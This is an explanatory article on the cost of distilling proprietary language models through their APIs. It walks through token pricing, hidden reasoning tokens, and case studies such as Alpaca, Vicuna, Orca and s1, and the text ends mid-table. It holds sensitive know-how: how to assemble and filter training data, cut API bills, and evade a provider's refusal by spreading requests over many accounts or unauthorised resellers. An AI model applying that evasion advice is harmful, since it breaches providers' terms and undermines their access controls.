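# What It Costs to Copy a Language Model's Capabilities Through Its API

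## How copying through an API works and how its cost is counted

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest language models private. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. The companies sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a prompt over the internet, and the company runs the model on its own machines and sends back the answer. The customer can keep the answers and train another model on them. Researchers call this distillation, and they call the original model the teacher and the new one the student.

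Published cost estimates range from a few dollars to several million. Much of the difference comes from what they count. Some include only the API bill, some add the computing used to train the student model, and some of the lowest are for an attack other than distillation.

### What the customer pays for and what comes back

Providers measure text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough English average of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token, so 2,000 tokens are about 1,500 words. An exchange, often called a query or a request, is one prompt and its answer. The provider charges for both input and output tokens, usually at a much higher rate for output.

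The output count often includes text that the customer never sees. Many current models write a step-by-step reasoning trace before the final answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic both hide it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, has a sample usage record with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are hidden reasoning. OpenAI bills all 1,186 output tokens, though the customer can read at most 162 of them. If the model reaches its output limit while still reasoning, the customer can pay without getting an answer.

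Anthropic's arrangement is similar. According to its documentation page *Thinking*, a customer can request a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, but no setting returns the original. The customer still pays for every token of the original. Several newer Claude models may also refuse prompts meant to elicit the reasoning in the visible answer.

### From prompts to a student

The copier first chooses prompts, which largely determine what the student can learn, so someone who wants a model that is good at mathematics sends mathematics problems. A program submits the prompts and saves the answers. The copier then removes refusals, duplicates and incomplete answers, as well as wrong answers where it can check them, for example against a known solution or by running the code. The last step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the copier takes a base model already pretrained on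 a very large body of text and adjusts its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the teacher's answer after each prompt.

The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, describes the same core procedure with some variations. A copier can have the teacher grade other models' answers and explain the grades, or criticise and improve a draft chain of reasoning. According to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter by a builder of open models, most distillation uses a strong model to process and refine existing data. This takes many input tokens to produce a few good training tokens, and the copier pays for all of them.

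### Text instead of probabilities

"Distillation" used to mean something narrower. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small classifier to match the whole set of probabilities that a large one gave to every possible answer. They called these probabilities soft targets. Take a picture of a BMW. An ordinary label contains the right answer and nothing else. The large model's probabilities also contain the fact that it found a garbage truck unlikely and a carrot far more unlikely still, which is information about how the model generalises. To make such small probabilities count in training, Hinton and colleagues divided the model's raw scores z by a "temperature" T before turning them into probabilities q:

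q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A higher temperature, T, flattens the distribution of a model's output probabilities. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that a large network made 67 test errors on a standard set of handwritten digits, while a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, which are its output probabilities, at a temperature of 20.

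A language model produces a set of probabilities like this at every token. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, by the count in Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, so at each position it computes about 100,000 probabilities. The API customer gets the one token that the model picked. With the teacher's full probabilities p, the student could minimise

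−Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log q_t(v),

where t runs over positions in the answer, v runs over the vocabulary, and q is now the student's own prediction. With text alone, the inner sum shrinks to a single term, and the student minimises −Σ_t log q_t(y_t), where y_t is the token the teacher actually wrote.

APIs once returned a little more than text. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returned up to five of the most likely tokens at each position, with their log-probabilities. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's top models of 2026, doesn't offer this option, because OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove it whenever reasoning is on, and reasoning can't be turned off on GPT-6 Astra. For this reason, Interconnects argues that distillation in Hinton's sense is impossible through such an API and that "synthetic data" is a better name for what people do now. Hinton and colleagues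 argued that soft targets carry much more information per example, so a student can often learn from much less data. Copying from text alone is therefore probably more expensive, since the copier presumably has to buy more exchanges to get the same result.

The teacher's owner can train a student on the teacher's probabilities or inner activations as well as its text. So can anyone distilling an open model under a permissive licence. The Frontier Model Forum counts both cases as authorised distillation. AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. According to Interconnects, internal distillation explains much of a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus.

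Training a model on another model's outputs without the provider's permission is often a breach of contract, because providers' terms have for years prohibited customers from using outputs to build competing models. According to Interconnects, academics and open-model builders in the United States worried about this prohibition in 2022 and 2023, then mostly stopped because no provider had acted against the smaller ones.

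### Imitating behaviour and recovering weights

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two measures of how good a copy is, accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the correct answer, and fidelity is the probability that it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. If the original gets a sum wrong and the copy gets it right, the copy gains accuracy but loses fidelity. The highest degree of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the two models agree on every possible input.

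Even a functionally equivalent copy can have different weights from the original. In the networks that Jagielski and colleagues studied, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so no set of queries can distinguish the two versions.

Training on a model's answers is a reasonable way to get accuracy, which is most of what someone copying a capability wants. Jagielski and colleagues argued that it is a poor way to get very high fidelity. Part of their argument was a theoretical result that a broad class of learning methods, including gradient descent, needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth to learn random networks. For fidelity, they instead used parameter extraction, computing the weights of a two-layer network directly from its outputs.

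Methods of this kind do not scale to a whole commercial language model. According to Carlini and colleagues, these models are orders of magnitude larger, contain components that the known attacks can't handle, and take discrete tokens as input, whereas the earlier attacks needed numbers that could be changed slightly. The researchers did recover the projection layer (the last matrix before the output) of some OpenAI models at very low cost. That layer can't answer questions or write code on its own, so the cost of recovering it doesn't indicate the cost of a working student model.

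### The teacher bill

For distillation, what the copier pays for the teacher's outputs is

teacher bill = exchanges × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

with token counts averaged per exchange. OpenAI calculates a customer's charge in the same way, with a further, lower rate for cached input, meaning prompt text that its servers have recently processed and can reuse.

In November 2026, two of the strongest public models had the same list price. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for Anthropic's model of that name, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor. Suppose a copier sends 100,000 prompts of 500 tokens each to either model and gets back answers of 2,000 tokens each. The 50 million input tokens cost $400 and the 200 million output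 tokens cost $8,000, so the copier pays $8,400 in total to query the teacher model.

Output accounts for about 95% of that bill. Doubling the length of the prompts would add $400, while doubling the length of the answers would nearly double the bill, to $16,400. The choice of teacher affects the bill even more. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who keeps a record of model prices, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 both at $0.10 and $0.50 for shorter prompts, one-eightieth of the price of Fable 5.2.

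| Output tokens per exchange | Bill for 100,000 exchanges at $8 / $40 | Same exchanges at $0.10 / $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $4,400 | $55 |
| 2,000 | $8,400 | $105 |
| 4,000 | $16,400 | $205 |
| 10,000 | $40,400 | $505 |
| 25,000 | $100,400 | $1,255 |

The bottom rows are plausible. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when it estimated how much text some large copying campaigns had collected, although part of that would be input. It also says that the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an openly documented model, held 20 billion tokens and that a developer could build such a set from API outputs. At $40 per million, 20 billion output tokens would cost $800,000.

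The cost can depend on the model's reasoning setting as well as on the model and the number of queries. Willison gives each new model the same short prompt, which asks for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's answer cost 11.55 cents at the "high" reasoning setting and 88.71 cents at "max". A hundred thousand exchanges like that would cost $11,550 at "high" and $88,710 at "max".

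A copier also pays for hidden reasoning tokens, which it can't see or train on. In OpenAI's sample record, the customer pays for about 7.3 output tokens for each visible one. At that ratio, a price of $40 per million billed tokens becomes nearly $300 per million visible tokens, and 100,000 visible answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $59,000 instead of $8,400. One small example can't establish a typical ratio, which must vary a good deal with the task.

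OpenAI takes 30% off GPT-6.2 Astra's rates for eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% off for those with an eight-hour window. Somebody assembling a training set can usually wait eight hours, which would reduce the cost from $8,400 to $5,040.

Both time and money limit copying through an API. Carlini and colleagues measured their own attack by its "token cost", which converts to dollars at the provider's prices, and its "query cost", meaning how long the attack takes. Most providers cap the number of requests a customer can make in a given period, so a copier with a single account may run short of time well before money.

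### Costs outside the teacher bill

Filtering raises the cost of each training example kept. If the copier keeps one answer in four, the $8,400 buys 25,000 training examples, and 100,000 would cost $33,600. The discarded answers include wrong or unusable ones and the empty ones, where the model reached its output limit while still reasoning.

The copier then trains the student on owned or rented hardware, at a cost that grows with the size of the student and the amount of text. If the base model is a free download, someone else has paid for its pretraining. Stanford researchers reported a cost of a few hundred dollars for Alpaca, their 2023 imitation of an OpenAI model, but that figure left out what Meta had spent on the base model.

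The cost of failed runs and staff time is harder to estimate. Interconnects reports many cases in which a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and describes getting such data to work as "fundamentally a research problem". The cost of the successful run doesn't include earlier runs or the salaries of the people who worked out what had gone wrong. Part of the work also can't be bought through an API. Developers now train the best models with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the student has to produce its own attempts at a task and learn from their scores. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing, according to Interconnects, and another model's attempts can't replace them.

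Last, the copier needs access. An ordinary customer opens an account and pays the list price. A company that the provider refuses to serve, or that expects the provider to close its account, has to spread its requests over many accounts or buy access from an unauthorised reseller. The reseller's price may differ from the list price.

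## Alpaca and Vicuna: imitating a chatbot for hundreds of dollars

The best-known low figures date from March 2023, when two university groups each fine-tuned LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta had recently released, on the answers of an OpenAI model. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford, reported a total cost of less than $600. *Vicuna* (LMSYS, 2023), released seventeen days later by a group from several universities, reported a training cost of about $300. Both groups described their copy as nearly as good as the original. Both models are long obsolete, but the dispute over what they had copied applies to every cheap imitation since.

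### How 175 tasks became 52,000

A base model continues text. If someone types a question, it may well continue with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, a developer needs many examples of instructions with suitable answers, and paying people to write them is expensive. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had a language model write them instead. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and a worked example. GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, then produced the rest in a repeating cycle:

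1. A program put eight instructions into a prompt, six written by people and two generated earlier, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones.
2. A second prompt, containing 31 solved cases, had GPT-3 label each new instruction as a classification task (one with a small set of possible answers) or not.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and an answer for each instruction. For classification tasks it wrote the answer first and then an input to match. Otherwise the inputs tended to be all of one kind: for a task about detecting grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences.
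4. The program threw out near-duplicates, tasks involving images or graphs, and answers that merely repeated the input. The surviving tasks went into the pool for the next round.

This produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples for about $600. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that only 58% had an acceptable answer and only 54% were valid throughout. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on its own examples raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks, measured by overlap with a reference answer, from 6.8 to 39.9. GPT-3 learned to respond to an instruction and to stop when it had finished. It can hardly have learned new facts, since it had written the examples itself. Human ratings improved little when more than 16,000 instructions were used.

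*Self-Instruct* used the same model as teacher and student, but Taori and colleagues used two different models. Their teacher was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions well, and their student was the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters. They began with the same 175 tasks as *Self-Instruct*, but to save money they dropped the classification step, requested 20 instructions at a time and generated one worked example for each. This produced 52,000 instructions and answers.

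### Alpaca's bill, then and now

According to Stanford's announcement, the data cost less than $500 through the OpenAI API, and training took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, which would have cost less than $100 to rent from most cloud companies.

The number of tokens follows from the price. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, published on 1 March 2023, set the price of the ChatGPT model, gpt-3.5-turbo, at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens. That was a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003, as Willison (2023) noted the same day. Alpaca's teacher therefore cost $20 per million tokens, with a single rate for input and output:

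$500 ÷ $20 per million tokens = 25 million tokens

That is at most about 480 tokens for each of the 52,000 examples. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) puts Alpaca's finished training data at 4.4 million tokens, or about 85 per example. If the bill was close to $500, more than four-fifths of it paid for sample tasks repeated in every prompt and for output that the program discarded. The figures for *Self-Instruct* imply a similar share. Its $600 bought about 30 million tokens at the same rate, and the text that the researchers kept comes to roughly 4 million.

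The split between input and output affects what the dataset would cost now, because output has become five times as expensive as input. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. If 4.4 million of the 25 million tokens were output, the dataset would cost about $430, and if all of them were, it would cost $1,250. With GPT-6 Luna, it would cost about $4.30, or $12.50 at most. Any hidden reasoning would be extra. An Alpaca-sized dataset from a top model therefore costs about what it did in 2023, and one from a cheap model costs perhaps a hundredth as much. Part of that fall had happened before Stanford's announcement, since 25 million tokens would have cost $50 on gpt-3.5-turbo, which had been released twelve days earlier.

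The base model was the larger expense. LMSYS lists 82,000 chip-hours for pretraining the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, while Stanford used 24 for fine-tuning. Stanford's upper limit on the fine-tuning cost works out to a little over $4 per chip-hour. At that rate, pretraining would have cost Meta about $340,000.

### Ninety wins to eighty-nine

The five student authors compared Alpaca with its teacher, text-davinci-003, by judging pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. The prompts came from the *Self-Instruct* evaluation set and covered everyday jobs such as emails, social media posts and office tasks. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

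With only 179 comparisons, chance alone could move the result by about seven percentage points either way, so Alpaca's true win rate might have been anywhere from 43% to 58%. The choice of prompts is a bigger problem, since a request for a polite email tests very little of what a model knows. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity. They also reported that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. Alpaca had clearly picked up text-davinci-003's style, though. Its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's were short.

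### Vicuna's free teacher

Vicuna's builders collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. The conversations already contained both the users' questions and ChatGPT's answers, so the builders did not query ChatGPT themselves and paid nothing for its answers.

The reported cost therefore covers only training, which was about $300 for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna and $140 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Training the larger model took a day on eight A100 chips. This would have cost around $1,000 at ordinary rates, but the group rented spot instances, which are spare cloud machines that the provider can take back at any moment.

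Buying the conversations would also have been affordable. Zheng and colleagues, many of whom had built Vicuna, later trained a version on 370 million tokens. That much text would have cost $740 at gpt-3.5-turbo's 2023 price. The actual cost would have been higher, because a program holding a long conversation through the API resends the earlier turns as input each time. Vicuna's developers got their conversations for free, but someone starting with no data would have paid at least three times what Vicuna appeared to cost.

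### What "90% of ChatGPT quality" meant

LMSYS announced Vicuna with a headline claiming "90%* ChatGPT Quality" and, in a note marked by the asterisk, called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". It had used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to write 80 questions in eight categories and to score each answer out of ten. Vicuna's scores totaled 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

The ratio of two such scores does not measure how much of one model's ability another has. In the same test, the original LLaMA, without fine-tuning, scored 513 to Vicuna's 694. That ratio would put LLaMA at 74% of Vicuna's quality, but GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90% of the questions.

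GPT-4's verdicts also depended on which answer came first in the prompt. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, repeated the comparison in both orders. Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second. The verdict changed with the order on 37 of the 80 questions, but on only 4 when Vicuna was compared with the much weaker Alpaca. So GPT-4 could reliably tell a good chatbot from a bad one, but it was unreliable at comparing two of similar quality, which is what a claim of near-parity requires.

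Zheng and colleagues examined the method more thoroughly and found other faults. They padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of an existing list. GPT-4 judged the padded version better 8.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 91.3% of the time. GPT-4 also accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials on maths questions. In one case, it correctly calculated the total price of some books as $280 when asked directly, but endorsed an answer of $295 when acting as a judge. The errors fell to 3 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then consult its own solution.

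They nonetheless defended the method. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with expert human judges 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81%. Swapping the order of the answers and counting a changed verdict as a tie deals with much of the position problem, but the problem persists. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

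Agreement with people is only reassuring if people judge well, and a study from Berkeley soon gave reason to doubt that they did.

### Style without knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built their own imitations of ChatGPT to vary the amount of data and the base model separately. Their main dataset, all of it free, combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the two smaller LLaMA models on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

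About 70 paid crowdworkers then compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers write that the imitations' quality surprised them at first.

The benchmark results were different. Gudibande and colleagues tested general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and the broad imitations did not improve on their base models in any of these areas. Some got worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before imitation and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. Switching to a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

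To explain why the crowdworkers had missed this, the researchers measured how closely the imitations followed ChatGPT's style. They also compared pairs of ChatGPT's own answers to the same prompt to estimate how close a perfect imitator would get.

| Measure of style | LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
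| Uses a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Overlap in words with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |

Most of the change came with the first 20 million tokens, which would have cost $40 at gpt-3.5-turbo's price. By 150 million, the imitation's answers were nearly as close to ChatGPT's in these respects as two ChatGPT answers were to each other. In one of the study's examples, both models answered a technical question about two machine-learning algorithms with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation's was entirely wrong. A crowdworker who didn't know the subject would have had trouble telling them apart. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowdworkers'.

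Gudibande and colleagues explain the result by the difference in scale between pretraining and fine-tuning. A model acquires its knowledge from an enormous amount of text in pretraining, and fine-tuning on perhaps a thousandth as much mainly teaches it to draw on what it already knows. Fine-tuning may even do harm, because if the teacher's answers contain facts that the student lacks, the student learns to make confident statements whether or not it has any basis for them.

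Copying one well-defined skill worked much better than copying the whole chatbot, and it was cheaper. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, starting from ten samples. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 20 to 27, nearly two-thirds of the way to ChatGPT's. Even at 200 tokens per example, the data would have cost about $2.40. A model trained this way would presumably gain little on other kinds of task.

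The study has limits, several of which its authors point out. ChatGPT's scores may have been inflated if its training data included the test questions. The researchers chose prompts in simple ways and used only supervised fine-tuning, although a copier could also have the teacher grade the student's attempts. Their conclusion concerned weak base models imitating a much stronger teacher. They wrote that when two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the other's persona and behaviour.

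### Replies from larger and richer datasets

Vicuna's own builders gave a partial reply within weeks. Zheng and colleagues tested several versions of the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects, and on MT-bench, their set of 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 scored the MT-bench answers out of ten.

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
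| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | not published | 70.0 | 7.94 |

Training on a selection of 3,000 conversations, or 4.8 million tokens, gave the smaller Vicuna its full gain in GPT-4's marks, but its exam score kept rising as the data grew. The rise in exam score conflicts with the Berkeley study, which found no benefit on the same exam from up to 150 million tokens of similar material. Differences in training settings or data might explain the conflict, but neither paper settles the question. The exam gains were modest. At 13 billion parameters, the largest dataset closed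 just over a fifth of the gap to GPT-3.5, and the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA did as well as the best 7-billion-parameter Vicuna.

In June 2023, Microsoft researchers published Orca. They argued that earlier imitations had been trained on too few examples, with too little detail in the answers. They collected about 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4, over a hundred times Alpaca's total, and instructed both models to explain their reasoning step by step. The model they trained on these answers was again a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna and about level with ChatGPT, though well below GPT-4.

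Orca weakens the claim that imitation can transfer only style. But it fits the rest of the Berkeley argument fairly well, since Gudibande and colleagues had said that broad imitation would need far more data, and that the data would have to be better and more varied. Orca's prompts also came from a large collection of existing language tasks, which resemble benchmark questions more than ShareGPT chats do, so some of its success may have been narrow imitation across very many tasks.

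Collecting six million exchanges would cost $180,000 at GPT-6 Astra's list price or $1,800 at GPT-6 Luna's, assuming each exchange has 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

### When imitation transfers ability

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) suggests that the student's results depend on how well the teacher's text fits the student, as well as on the amount of text. It describes an experiment that trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to have a character trait, such as concern for animal welfare, starting from answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In one version GPT-4.1 rewrote these answers, and in the other the student rewrote them itself. Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites produced the stronger trait but lowered the student's score more on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. A stronger teacher did not remove the damage, which seemed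 to depend on how close the text was to the student's own way of writing. A copier who pays for the most capable teacher may therefore get a worse student on some measures, unless they spend part of the budget on adapting the answers.

Imitation can also pass on knowledge while the copied manner causes problems, the reverse of the 2023 pattern. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) covers agents, which are models that use tools to complete tasks over many steps. After fine-tuning on an expert model's work, a weaker model applied the expert's method for specialised calculations in 76.1% of cases, up from 30.8%. The share of its failures due to missing knowledge fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.5%. But it also copied the expert's style of planning, which it could not follow through. On a payroll audit, it found the correct answer but kept checking its work and never submitted it, so it scored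 zero. The fine-tuning adjusted few of the model's weights, and a fuller kind might have worked better. The paper's remedy is to correct the weaker model's own attempts instead of having it imitate the expert's.

Imitation may be most useful as preparation for reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that training a search agent had to begin with supervised fine-tuning, because without it the model's attempts were too badly formed to grade. The paper describes imitation as teaching the form of a task, with the model's performance limited by the demonstrator's ability.

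A copier's results also depend on how much the base model already knows, which is the factor that has changed most since Alpaca. By 2025 the freely available base models were far stronger than LLaMA, and s1 needed only a thousand worked solutions to get one of them to reason at length about mathematics.

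## Reasoning models trained on a thousand to a million worked solutions

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that wrote a long reasoning trace before each answer and did well at mathematics and programming. OpenAI hid the traces. Google released a similar model that December, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and at first let users read its reasoning, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had visible traces and open weights that anyone could download. By early February, several groups had used such traces to turn ordinary language models into reasoning models, one of which cost less than $50, according to news reports.

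Most of these groups tested their student models on AIME 2024, an American math competition for strong high-school students. It has 30 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

### Why a worked solution teaches more than an answer

An AIME answer alone gives the student model only a few tokens to learn from, while a reasoning trace gives it thousands, all of which count in the training loss. The "$50" model, s1, was trained on only 1,000 examples, but they contain 4.7 million tokens, slightly more than Alpaca's 52,000 examples contain.

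From traces, a student can also learn to split up a problem, check its results and go back when an approach fails. These skills matter because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it usually has to solve a hard problem in steps, writing down intermediate results and building on them.

The kind of worked solution matters a lot. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. Training on 100,000 step-by-step solutions from the public NuminaMath collection lowered the model's AIME score from 16.5 to 6.5, while training on 817 long solutions with frequent checks of their results raised it to 57.1. The two sets also contained different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

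A later experiment came closer to doing so. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model learned to carry out tasks on websites from a stronger model's recorded attempts. It completed 41.5% of the test tasks after training on the full records and 33.6% after training on the same records without the reasoning.

### How s1 got from 59,029 questions to 1,000

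In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to build a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half were mathematics problems from NuminaMath, and the rest included science olympiad questions, crossword clues and 182 problems from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in statistics. They sent every question to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking through its API and saved the reasoning trace and the solution. The traces averaged 3,600 tokens.

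Then they discarded more than 98% of the questions. They first removed those for which the API had returned an error, leaving 54,116, and then those with formatting faults, such as references to missing images, leaving 51,581. Next they had two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, attempt each question and dropped any that either model could solve, which left 24,496. For variety, they made the final selection by repeatedly picking a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring questions with long traces. They took 384 of the final thousand directly from sources they trusted, without applying the later filters.

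Besides Gemini, the researchers used another proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to grade the Qwen models' attempts and sort the questions by subject. If each attempt took one request to grade, two attempts at each of 51,581 questions would require about 103,000 requests. Counting those to Gemini, the researchers probably sent well over 150,000 requests to proprietary models to obtain 1,000 training examples.

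A later Claude model judged the final solution correct in only 53.6% of those examples. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the incorrect ones on purpose because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the thousand examples, going through the set five times. This took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
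|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the teacher | 60.0 | not tested | not tested |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

MATH500 has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions. The student beat o1-preview in mathematics but scored well below it in science.

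"Budget forcing" controls how long the student reasons. A program can cut the reasoning short and make the student answer. It can also stop the student from finishing and add the word "Wait", which sometimes makes the student find a mistake. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most, if not all, of the relation between s1's reasoning length and its score to cutting the reasoning short. Budget forcing added only two AIME problems to the score and required nothing from Gemini, so the score of 50.0 without it better measures what the student learned from the traces.

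Muennighoff and colleagues also tested whether the filtering was worthwhile. A thousand examples chosen at random gave an AIME score of 36.7, and a thousand chosen only for variety gave 26.7, the same as the untrained model. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3, one problem more than the selected thousand, but took 394 chip-hours. That comparison is very uncertain because the test has so few problems, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points worse than the selected thousand to 20 points better.

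The researchers could have bought fewer than half as many traces from Gemini if they had applied the difficulty filter first, because the filter used only the Qwen models' attempts. Anyone who reuses their published questions needs only 1,000 new traces. A week after releasing s1, the researchers themselves had DeepSeek-R1 answer the same questions and trained a better student, s1.1, on the results.

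### What the fifty dollars paid for

The figure of under $50 came from press coverage, such as SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI’s o1-preview* (2025). Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* specified that the figure referred to cloud computing credits. Niklas Muennighoff put the hardware cost at about $20, according to SiliconANGLE.

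Both figures match the cost of the final training run alone. A rival project, Sky-T1, paid about $450 for 152 chip-hours on the same type of chip, or $2.96 an hour. At that rate, s1's 7 chip-hours cost $21. The comparison run on all 59,000 examples would have cost about $1,170, more than fifty times as much as the final run that made headlines.

Gemini's answers may have cost the researchers nothing. *Gemini Thinks Faster*, a news item about the model's January 2025 update, notes that Google gave free API access while the model was still "experimental". The s1 paper does not report API costs for Gemini or Claude.

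Another copier may have to pay for the teacher model's output. The 59,029 traces contained about 212 million tokens, which would cost $8,500 at $40 per million, the output price of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, or $106 at $0.50 per million, the output price of the cheapest OpenAI and Anthropic models. The thousand examples that the researchers kept would cost less than $190 at the higher rate, so someone who budgeted for only those examples would underestimate the bill by a factor of about 45.

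### Five other projects and their teachers

A few weeks before s1 came out, NovaSky, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, released *Sky-T1*, a model trained on 17,000 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Stratos* reused NovaSky's procedure with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. For *LIMO*, Ye and colleagues combined human-written solutions with solutions from several open-weight models, including R1. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built a much larger dataset for *OpenThoughts*, with 1.2 million examples. DeepSeek also trained smaller students on about 800,000 examples from its own models.

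All of them fine-tuned Qwen models. In the table, a dash means that there is no dollar figure.

| Student and size | Teacher | Open-weight teacher? | Examples | Teacher bill | Training cost | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, 32 billion | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 1,000 of 59,029 | Possibly $0 | About $20 | 50.0 |
| s1.1, 32 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,000 | — | — | 56.7 |
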